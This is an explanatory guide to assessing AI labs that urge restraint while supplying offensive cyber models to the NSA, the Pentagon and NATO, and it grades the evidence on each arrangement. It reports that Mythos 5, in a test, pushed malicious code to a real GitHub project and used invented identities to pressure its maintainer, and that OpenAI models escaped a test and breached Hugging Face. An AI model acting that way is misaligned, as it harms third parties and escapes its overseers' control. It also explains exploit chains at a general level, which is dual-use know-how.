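# How to assess AI labs that call for restraint while supplying offensive cyber capability

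## What offensive cyber capability is and what restraint can mean

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to enter, spy on, alter or disrupt computer systems without their owners' consent. For decades it depended on a small number of highly trained people, most of them in intelligence services, armed forces and criminal groups. AI models can now do much of that work. Some companies that build these models warn that the technology is dangerous and ask for limits on it, while supplying it to intelligence agencies and militaries.

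Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is one example of a lab in both roles. In a letter in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the founders warn that authoritarian governments may use AI to build surveillance states. They also list cybersecurity and intelligence collection among the areas in which they already work with American governments and US allies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly hacks with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws (Semafor, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also runs cyber programmes.

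### One flaw, from discovery to patch or intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Programming mistakes are the usual cause. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, also lists design decisions, bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems.

Ferry is an invented program that hospitals and ministries use to send each other large files. Every upload begins with a file name and a number that gives the name's length in bytes. Ferry reserves 256 bytes of memory for the name but never checks the number against that limit. If the number is 400, Ferry copies 400 bytes, and the extra 144 overwrite the neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the next instruction the program will run.

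Someone finds this flaw by reading the code, or by sending Ferry thousands of malformed uploads until it crashes. A crash alone doesn't prove that an attacker can get in, so the next step is to develop an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Here the exploit is an upload whose surplus bytes replace the stored address with one that leads to the sender's instructions. Modern operating systems randomize the layout of memory to make such addresses hard to guess, so the exploit may need a second flaw that leaks an address. Specialists call the combination an exploit chain. Once it works, a stranger can run commands on any Ferry server on the internet without a password.

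Up to this point, a defender and an attacker may have done identical work. A defender also writes a working exploit, to convince Ferry's maker that the flaw is serious and later to test the repair. The two differ in whether they tell the maker about the flaw and whether they use the exploit against a system without its owner's consent.

The defender tells Ferry's maker about the flaw. The maker adds the missing check and publishes an update, which each hospital and ministry then has to install. Installation is often the slow part, and CERT/CC lists reducing the number of vulnerable installations as fast as possible as one goal of this work. The published update also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that delays is worse off than before. An attacker tells nobody, picks a ministry, sends the upload, takes control of the server and looks for a way into the machines behind it.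 The exploit keeps its value for as long as Ferry's maker doesn't know about the flaw, and during that time every other Ferry user is exposed too, including those in the attacker's own country.

The flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it and so has no fix, but the term is also used in other ways. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack, which differ over whether the maker was unaware, the public was unaware or no fix existed. Suppose a researcher reports the Ferry flaw in March, the maker publishes the update in May and a ministry installs it in July. A break-in in April uses a zero-day exploit as Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* defines it, because no patch exists yet, even though the maker has known about the flaw for a month. By June the maker knows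 and a patch exists, so a break-in involves no zero-day in either sense, but it still succeeds against the ministry, which has not installed the update. CERT/CC reads the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret as using a narrow sense, in which neither the maker nor the public knows about the flaw.

The loose use of "zero-day" matters when a lab publishes a count. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* recounts that Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, 99 percent of them still undefended on the day of the announcement. That percentage does not show how many of the software makers already knew about the flaws. More relevant here, Anthropic also said that engineers without formal security training asked Mythos in the evening for a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine,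 and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model had done all the work that defenders and attackers have in common, from finding the flaw to writing the exploit. This capability is dual use because it serves both protection and attack. A lab can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but a request for an exploit looks much the same whoever sends it. The lab can, however, check the customer, the target and what happens to the flaw afterwards.

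### Espionage, disruption and authorised testing

An intruder who copies files from a ministry's server commits espionage, while one who alters the records or shuts the server down commits disruption. The *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls both an "attack", which it defines as any attempt to gain unauthorised access, or to compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That term is too broad for an assessment, because states routinely spy on one another and seldom treat it as an act of war, whereas disruption can stop a hospital or a power station.

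Spying and preparing an attack are hard to tell apart from outside because both require the same access to a target's systems. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that Chinese operators are burrowing into US critical infrastructure to prepare for an attack in some later crisis. An owner who finds such an intruder cannot tell from the access alone whether it is there to spy or to prepare an attack. A lab that has helped a customer gain access cannot tell either, because the customer can change its purpose later without needing the lab again.

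Authorised testing, which security staff call red-teaming, uses the same techniques with the owner's permission. A US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified American government systems during such a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Cyber Command does related work abroad. Rudd counted more than two dozen missions in 2025 in which its personnel searched partner countries' networks for intruders, with those countries' participation.

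Permission to test covers a particular system, but a model may act outside it. In July 2026, testers asked Mythos 5, a later version, to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic, which had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, says the attempt failed. This account comes from *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), which draws on reviews by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Because "defensive testing" describes only what was authorised, an assessor still has to ask which systems the model reached.

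### An agency that protects and spies

The NSA, the most important customer in this report, leads US government work in cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* divides this work into foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. NSA's *Mission*, a page from an older version of the agency's website, described the two missions as keeping foreign adversaries away from sensitive or classified national security information, and collecting and processing intelligence from foreign signals, partly to support military operations. Both pages add that the NSA enables computer network operations.

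Cyber Command is a military organisation separate from the National Security Agency (NSA). It conducts offensive and defensive cyber operations, including in the current war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*. One officer leads both organisations. This "dual-hat" post dates from 2010, when the Pentagon housed the new command beside the NSA so that it could use the agency's people and equipment. The arrangement began as a temporary measure, and Congress later barred separating the two until Cyber Command has its own systems and tools, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*. Rudd, who took the post in March 2026, told senators that the arrangement lets him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war". He also said that Cyber Command uses AI for intelligence collection and exploitation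 and for detection.

A reorganisation now under way at the NSA may move its internal boundaries. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said the agency will replace its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The sources expect the agency's elite hacking group to join the global intelligence centre. It was still unclear how the change would affect relations with Cyber Command.

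When a lab supplies the NSA, its model may scan American government networks for flaws, help to read a foreign ministry's mail, or prepare access that Cyber Command later uses to shut down a system. The existence of a contract with the agency does not show which of these uses it covers.

### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint here means a limit that a lab accepts or asks for, and such limits can fall on four different things.

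A lab can restrain development by declining to build a capability or by stopping until it can handle the result safely. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the commentator itbb, compares this commitment to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The 2026 version of the policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that pausing while less careful labs continued would only change who led the race.

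Restraint on release means limiting who can use an existing model. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered vetted access, meaning it supplied the model only to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had models of this class in February, made none generally available until June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Thezvi, whose blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Amodei's statement in full, accepts that such decisions were costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of them. Limits that a government imposes should be recorded separately and earn a lab no credit for restraint. Kumari recounts one such case in June, when US export controls made Anthropic suspend access to two models.

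Limits on use apply to customers who already have the model. Anthropic's usage policy rules out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused. In response, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, and it can bar the supplier from defence work.

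Restraint can also mean slowing the whole industry, whose pace no single company controls. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. A company that makes such a conditional offer and keeps building at full speed has broken no promise, though critics may doubt that it means the offer. In the same month Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for all frontier developers, which would be binding only if a legislature adopted them. Offensive cyber operations were one of the proposal's four risk categories.

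A lab can keep one of these limits while breaking another. A hypothetical lab could withhold a model from the public as promised, but give it to a police agency and knowingly let the agency use it for mass surveillance, which the lab's own policy forbids. Anthropic kept its limits on use in its dispute with the Pentagon, despite serious consequences, but gave up its unilateral pledge on development. Openly giving up a pledge is different from secretly breaking one, although anyone who relied on the pledge loses it either way.

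A charge of hypocrisy is testable only if it names a promise, a date and an act that contradicts the promise. Supplying a spy agency that hacks foreign governments may violate none of Anthropic's published limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the company probably sees no conflict, since its demands to the Pentagon were about protecting US citizens. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* likewise says there is not necessarily a breach, and notes that critics object even to the appearance of taking part.

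### The dilemma

Suppose a lab believes its own warnings. It has a model that can break into well-defended systems, and an intelligence agency of its country's elected government asks for the model.

The case for supplying offensive cyber capability to a government starts from the likelihood that others will soon have it. Goldstein expects rival companies to reproduce such abilities within months, and Semafor puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading ones. Rudd told senators that adversaries already use AI for similar purposes. If that is right, a lab's refusal delays one government's access but barely hinders its rivals, and the agency loses months it could have spent learning what is coming and preparing for it. According to Mail.ru's *СМИ*, a source close to Anthropic went further and told the Financial Times that the best way to build an effective defence is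 to build an effective offence. On this view, the danger of the technology is itself a reason to supply it.

The case for refusing to supply offensive capability starts from the same danger. Models find flaws faster than people repair them, and an agency that wants to get into foreign networks has a reason to leave some flaws open. Its rivals see the new capability and cannot know that its purpose is protective, so they build their own, a pattern that international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Kaplan's argument about pausing alone has the same weakness when applied to supply, since, as Memorandum points out, every participant in every arms race has reasoned that way. Supplying an elected government does not remove the risk of abuse either. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's defence ministry whom Freedom Bunker cites, observes that surveillance states used to have too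 few officers to read what they collected, and that AI ends the shortage for any government. Finally, a lab that earns money and influence from the capability is poorly placed to call for a slowdown, because officials in Beijing could reasonably take its appeal as a request that China disarm first.

Both sides accept that the capability is dangerous. They disagree about what a lab's refusal to supply it would change and how other states would react if the lab did supply it. Evidence can inform both questions.

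### The questions in order

The order of the questions matters because each answer depends on the earlier ones. For example, we can't tell whether a sale breaks a promise until we know what the lab sold. At every step, a document or a named person's statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous source. The same questions apply to every company.

1. What does the lab supply, to whom, and how close do its staff stand to actual operations?
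2. What had the lab promised at that time about development, release, use or pace, and does the supply contradict any of it?
3. Which reasons does the lab itself give, and which have commentators supplied on its behalf?
4. Would someone else provide the same thing if this lab refused, how soon, and how good would the substitute be?
5. Does work on attack improve defence in fact? In the Ferry case this means asking whether the maker heard about the flaw and whether the hospitals installed the update.
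6. Who can limit the use, who can see it while it happens, and who can stop it? A clause in a contract is of little help if the lab cannot observe a classified network.
7. After all this, do the lab's calls for restraint still deserve belief, and from whom? A legislator in Washington and a negotiator in Beijing may have good grounds to answer differently.

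## Establishing what a lab supplies and how closely it is involved

A lab may sell a spy agency the same chatbot it sells to a bank, or its engineers may help the agency's hackers in person. Journalists tend to describe both as "working with" the agency. Before judging such work, an assessor needs to know which arrangement the lab has and how good the evidence for it is.

### Five degrees of involvement

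The degree of involvement is how close a lab stands to an operation. The known cases fit on a scale of five steps, starting with the most distant:

1. General model: the government buys what other customers buy, though perhaps on its own secure network.
2. Vetted access: any customer who passes the lab's check can get the same model, which often refuses fewer requests.
3. Adapted version: the lab changes the model for one agency, for instance by training it on that agency's tasks.
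4. Placed engineers: the lab's employees work inside the agency and help it use the model.
5. Participation: the lab's employees help to choose a target, break into a system or supervise a model while it does so.

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to read the files of a foreign ministry that uses Ferry, the invented file-transfer program with the faulty upload check. A general model will probably refuse to write the exploit, so the agency's staff do most of the work themselves. A model provided under vetted access may write it on request. The lab might also adapt a model to the old file-transfer software the agency often finds abroad, or send an engineer to show the staff how to run a hundred copies of the model on Ferry's code. If that engineer fixes the exploit after it fails against the ministry's server, the lab has taken part in the operation.

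A lab usually knows more about an operation the more closely it is involved. A company that sold an agency a general model can truthfully say it doesn't know which ministry the agency is targeting. An engineer who works inside the agency may well know, and one who repairs the exploit certainly does.

However, an assessor can infer little about a model's power from how closely the lab is involved. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its general models, completed a 32-step cyber simulation called The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. An agency that bought such a model and could get past its refusals might gain more hacking capability than an agency that uses a specially adapted version to plan supply convoys. An assessor should therefore record the model's capabilities separately from how closely the lab's staff are involved in its use.

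The evidence also varies in strength. A contract shows what the parties agreed to do, but not whether they did it. A company's own document is better evidence for awkward facts it admits than for successes it claims. A named official has to answer for a statement later, but may be repeating what someone else said. An anonymous source may offer more information than any of these, but readers can't judge the source's motives. It helps to grade each claim separately, because the same article often mixes well-supported facts with guesses.

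### Anthropic and the NSA

In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It was available through Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments. Later that month, the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off in the dispute over limits on Claude's use.

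The first sign of the NSA's interest in Mythos came in April, when two anonymous sources told Axios' *Scoop* that the agency was using Mythos Preview. One of them said that other parts of the Defense Department used it too. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but had named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among the rest. It was unclear how the agency used the model, and other recipients mostly scanned their own systems for flaws. The report therefore supported the claim that the NSA had vetted access, but no claim about foreign targets. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not reply. By contrast, the NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access through the UK AI Security Institute.

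In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA. Mail.ru attributes this to two people familiar with the situation, who said the engineers advise the agency and adapt models to specific tasks. The Financial Times also said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. But according to TechSpot's account of the report, it was unclear whether Mythos had played a part in any active campaign or whether Anthropic's staff had helped with live hacking. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, which is a judgement about what Mythos could do rather than a report of how it has been used. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

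By August, the New York Times had published more detail on the targets. According to the Hindustan Times's summary of that article, the Pentagon's restrictions still applied, but the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally. Officials said the agency was using it to test American military networks and to search for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Further tests were under way to find out whether Mythos could hack highly protected foreign networks.

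This is the most specific public account of offensive use, but it does not establish whether the agency contacted any foreign network. Searching a network for weaknesses could mean sending traffic to the real machines or studying a copy of the software they run. In the Ferry case, the NSA could find the faulty upload check without connecting to the ministry's network. Either way, the reported tests go beyond defence because their purpose is to learn how to get in, but they do not show that the agency has used Mythos to break into anything. The August account also gives no new information about what Anthropic's engineers do.

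Anthropic's closest on-the-record statement about this work is the founders' letter in its prospectus. Because it comes from the company itself, the letter is strong evidence that Anthropic does intelligence work for governments. It does not show that the NSA has six Anthropic engineers or whose networks they help to examine.

A federal judge overturned the supply-chain risk designation in late August, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The ruling does not show whether the NSA has moved from experiments to routine use.

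### The claim that Mythos hacked the NSA

In June 2026 a claim spread on social media that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems and that the agency had confirmed it. The NSA had issued no statement. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traces the claim to remarks on 11 June by Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner was arguing that the government should test new models faster before their release. He said General Rudd had told him in a private briefing that Mythos "broke into" almost all of "our classified systems" within hours, during authorised testing. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, quoted Warner accurately on X, and other users passed the quotation on without the part about testing. Joshi supplied the missing context on 21 June.

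Three days after the correction, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) still carried the dramatic version in its headline, although the text mentioned the NSA's own tests. The headline also referred only to the NSA's systems, while Warner had spoken of classified systems in general.

The sources disagree about what Mythos did in the tests. Constantin points out that the official who described them to the Associated Press said only that Mythos found flaws within hours, not that it exploited them that quickly. In Warner's account, Mythos broke in, but that account reached the public second-hand. Nobody has published enough about the tests to settle which account is right.

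The episode strengthened the evidence for the defensive use of Mythos. A senator, speaking under his own name, has said that the head of the NSA described tests of the model on classified American systems. The evidence for its offensive use is weaker because all the sources are anonymous.

### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI publishes much more about its cyber programmes, so they are easier to place on the scale, though most of the detail comes from the company itself.

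The programmes date back to a December 2025 plan to let only known partners use the latest models for security work. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI had begun planning for each new model as if it would reach "high" cyber capability. OpenAI used "high" to mean that a model can write working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants.

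By May 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had three levels of access, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Customers who passed a check called Trusted Access for Cyber got the same model with safeguards adjusted to defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Authorised testers got a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was the most permissive.

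In August OpenAI rearranged Daybreak into two tiers, which *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for finding flaws, investigating intrusions and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for cyber work, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. The training made the model better at tasks such as finding zero-days and building exploit chains, and it also made the model refuse less often.

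OpenAI runs a filter outside the model that screens requests and can block them. The model itself also tends to refuse because of its training. The Daybreak Blue tier removes the filter but leaves that tendency in place, while the Daybreak Red tier supplies a model with different training.

OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests for exploit chains, ways around a login, ways to gain unauthorized rights on a machine, and similar things. At the rates OpenAI reports, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply with 15 of 1,000 such requests from an ordinary customer and 20 from a Blue customer. GPT-5.5-Cyber would comply with 573 and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 950. So for the most sensitive work, retraining the model has a far larger effect than removing the filter. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measures how often the model complies, not how often the resulting exploits work.

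One of OpenAI's example requests is for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's stored cookies. Stolen cookies can let someone into another person's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without the filter, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester who has the target company's permission needs the same program as a thief, so the justification for supplying it depends on who the customer is.

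For that check, OpenAI relies on identity verification, monitoring, rules on approved use and legal attestations. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Daybreak Red* adds that the tier needs its own approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplies more permissive models because defenders kept running into refusals. Staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had this problem in July. OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and broken into the platform, and responders could not get leading AI models to help them, according to a security specialist cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

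A list of a lab's direct customers may be incomplete as a record of who uses its models, because the approved customer is not always the final user. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* names Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and a dozen others as partners that may build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services. An agency could in principle reach the models through one of these firms, much as the military reached Claude through Palantir.

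The model an approved customer receives can also change. The documentation gives Daybreak Red a single model name, which refers to whichever specialised model OpenAI has assigned to it. Customers who use that name can receive a stronger model without signing anything new, so any description of what OpenAI supplies needs a date.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its risk framework. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High". In OpenAI's test of turning known flaws into working exploits, the new model scored 48.5 percent and the old one 32.1 percent. No one outside OpenAI had verified the results. OpenAI first gave the model to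 selected Daybreak Red customers, including security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks. The company is also backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

Company documents establish that all of this is vetted access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which offers Mythos to selected organisations, belongs at the same step. It had grown to roughly 200 organisations by late May, IBTimes UK reports, and they paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

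### NATO and other government defenders

OpenAI's government customers include military ones. OpenAI says it works with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cyber models, so they can protect allied networks. NATO's use for this has peaked at 300 billion tokens a month, a raw count that includes text an AI agent rereads at every step of a task. The figure indicates heavy use but doesn't show what the models were used for.

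OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre. In a new part of the training, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with Daybreak as part of the technical environment. OpenAI says the training stressed human oversight. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, likewise reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise.

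Network protection fits the description of Daybreak as a tool for defenders. The exercise is harder to classify, because "cyber operations" can include attack, and people who learn to run agents in an exercise can use the skill elsewhere. But the exercise does not target a real adversary, so OpenAI's support for it is not participation in an operation. That support resembles the help a placed engineer gives, but lasts only as long as the course.

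The other European customers that OpenAI names are mostly civilian. They include the EU's cyber agency ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. These too are cases of vetted access, and the information about them comes from OpenAI.

### The Pentagon contracts

The best evidence on OpenAI's other military work, and on Google and xAI, comes from more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these documents, which concern agreements worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and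 "warfighting". All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The companies must also give the Pentagon forecasts of the dangers that their next models may bring, as a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* shows. The military therefore learns early what to expect from upcoming models, a form of help that the five degrees do not capture.

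When the Pentagon announced the awards, OpenAI said it would provide custom versions of its models for national security, and Anthropic offered its adapted Claude Gov models, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

The contract papers also describe such a variant. Document P00003, which expands OpenAI's agreement, requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that they agreed to P00003, but both now deny having agreed to the phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording.

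The official answers do not inspire confidence. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said that it was not the final version. He promised to send the correct one but gave no date. The Pentagon's spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. The Intercept is itself suing OpenAI over copyright.

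The safest reading is that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, and that outsiders can't yet check whether it got one. The denials concern the phrase and leave open whether Mission Models exist. The version of the contract signed on 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining them, but the text beneath it is blacked out.

In its published statement on the deal, OpenAI says it is not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Axios had reported in February that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified military systems with their ordinary safeguards lifted. The two accounts concern different networks, and they could both be true even of the same model, because a customer can have a model whose outside filter is off while its safety training remains, as Daybreak Blue shows.

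The evidence that OpenAI places engineers with the government is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic does. Under a clause in the 27 February contract, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military, and they may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* confirms that it will have security-cleared, forward-deployed engineers helping the government. For Anthropic, the only evidence comes from anonymous sources. However, neither the contract nor OpenAI's statement says that its engineers will work on hacking.

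It is unclear whether the NSA and Cyber Command could use OpenAI's models under the agreement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in March that the agreement does not let intelligence agencies use the models without a further modification. As reported, that would exclude the NSA but not Cyber Command, which is a combatant command. One officer runs both organisations, so the distinction may matter less in practice. Altman also wrote this two months before the Pentagon announced new agreements for its classified networks.

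MeriTalk reports that those agreements, made in May 2026, brought in eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for what officials called "lawful operational use". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* mentions an earlier Pentagon deal to run xAI's Grok on classified systems. Contracts and official announcements therefore establish that Google and xAI supply general models. Axios adds that the unclassified versions had fewer safeguards.

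The public papers are too heavily redacted and incomplete to establish whether Google or xAI supplies offensive cyber capability. By September, the government had not yet handed over the two companies' contracts for classified networks. Biddle also found that OpenAI's February contract has a section on "System Oversight", whose contents are blacked out, while the released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. Such a section may be in the papers that are still missing. Neither Google nor xAI answered The Intercept's questions.

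### Participation, and a plan to enlist companies

No contract, official or anonymous source mentioned so far indicates that an AI lab's employee has taken part in a live cyber operation. The closest evidence is the Financial Times's reporting, which left open whether Anthropic's engineers had done so.

A new government programme could change this. In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was preparing to enlist companies against foreign cybercriminals but had not settled how to pay or protect them. Companies need protection because breaking into a server abroad can be a crime both at home and in the country where the server is located. Criminals also often work from hijacked computers, so the machine a company breaks into may belong to a hospital or a school.

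An AI lab could supply tools for this programme or take part in its operations. If a security firm takes a government contract to break into a ransomware gang's servers and uses GPT-6 Cyber to do it, the firm participates in the operation and OpenAI supplies vetted access. If OpenAI's own staff ran the model against the gang, OpenAI would participate too. Even supplying access raises a difficulty, because OpenAI approves Daybreak customers for "authorised" work, and in ordinary security testing the system's owner gives the authorisation. The gang would not authorise the break-in, so OpenAI would have to decide whether a government's permission is enough.

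### The cases on the scale

The table lists each supplier's position and the best available evidence for it. Some suppliers appear more than once because they have several arrangements at the same time.

| Degree | Supplier and customer | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General model | Google and xAI to the Pentagon | Contracts, in Biddle |
| General model | Anthropic to the military, through Palantir | Press report, in Axios |
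| Vetted access | OpenAI to NATO and European cyber agencies | Company document, from OpenAI |
| Vetted access | Anthropic to the NSA | Anonymous sources, in Axios; a named senator's account of tests, in IBTimes UK |
| Adapted version | OpenAI to the Pentagon | Contract document that both parties call a draft, in The Intercept |
| Adapted version | Anthropic to the NSA | Anonymous sources, in Mail.ru's summary of the Financial Times |
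| Placed engineers | OpenAI in the military | Contract, in Biddle; company statement, from OpenAI |
| Placed engineers | Anthropic in the NSA | Anonymous sources, in Mail.ru's summary of the Financial Times |
| Participation | None known | |

### Common errors in reading the evidence

The most common mistake is to treat access to a model as proof of its use in an attack. In the headline of its summary of a Financial Times report, The Decoder wrote that Mythos was "reportedly powering" NSA operations against China and Iran, but in the text below it wrote that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. A reader who sees only the headline will think the model has already been used inside Chinese networks. It helps to check which verb the original claim uses, because an agency may have a model, test it, look for flaws with it or enter a system with it, and each of these needs its own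 evidence.

Security terms also cause confusion. Infosecurity Magazine describes Daybreak Red as covering offensive cyber tasks, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* uses the phrase "offensive red teaming". To an outsider this sounds like hacking on behalf of a state, but security professionals use "offensive" to describe the technique. A bank that pays a red team to break into its own network is buying an offensive service, and OpenAI's programme page limits Red to authorised work of this kind. It is also a mistake to let the word "authorised" settle the matter, because it restricts the customer without changing the model's capability.

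"Forward-deployed engineer" is another misleading term. Software companies use it for staff who work at a customer's office and adapt the product to that customer's needs. It does not mean they work near a front line, although OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to go to commands in a theatre of war.

Repeated coverage can make weak evidence look strong. TechSpot, The Decoder, Semafor, Mail.ru and Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* report, in three languages, that the NSA uses Mythos for offence, but all five rely on the same Financial Times article. Axios and the New York Times did their own reporting, so the basic claim that the NSA has Mythos comes from three newsrooms, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. The claim about the six engineers comes from only one newsroom.

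Summaries also leave out unflattering details. OpenAI's announcement reports that its general model did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding flaws, at writing them up, and on a harder exploit test at its standard length. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task. Anyone who relied on the magazine's summary would overestimate how much the special training improves the model's skill, as opposed to making it refuse less often.

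Finally, it is easy to mistake a customer's operation for the lab's. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The report shows how directly a military can use a supplied model in combat, but it does not show that anyone from Anthropic took part. Likewise, a break-in at the ministry that uses Ferry would not by itself show whether the lab's engineer was in the room.

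## Comparing the supply with what the lab has promised

Supplying offensive cyber capability breaks a lab's promise only if the lab made one that rules it out. AI labs' promises are spread across usage policies, safety frameworks, contracts and their chief executives' essays. Labs also revise these documents and write special terms for governments, and the public may never see those terms. An assessor who judges a spy agency's contract by the rules for ordinary customers, or this year's conduct by last year's policy, will report false breaches and miss real ones.

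### How to read a commitment

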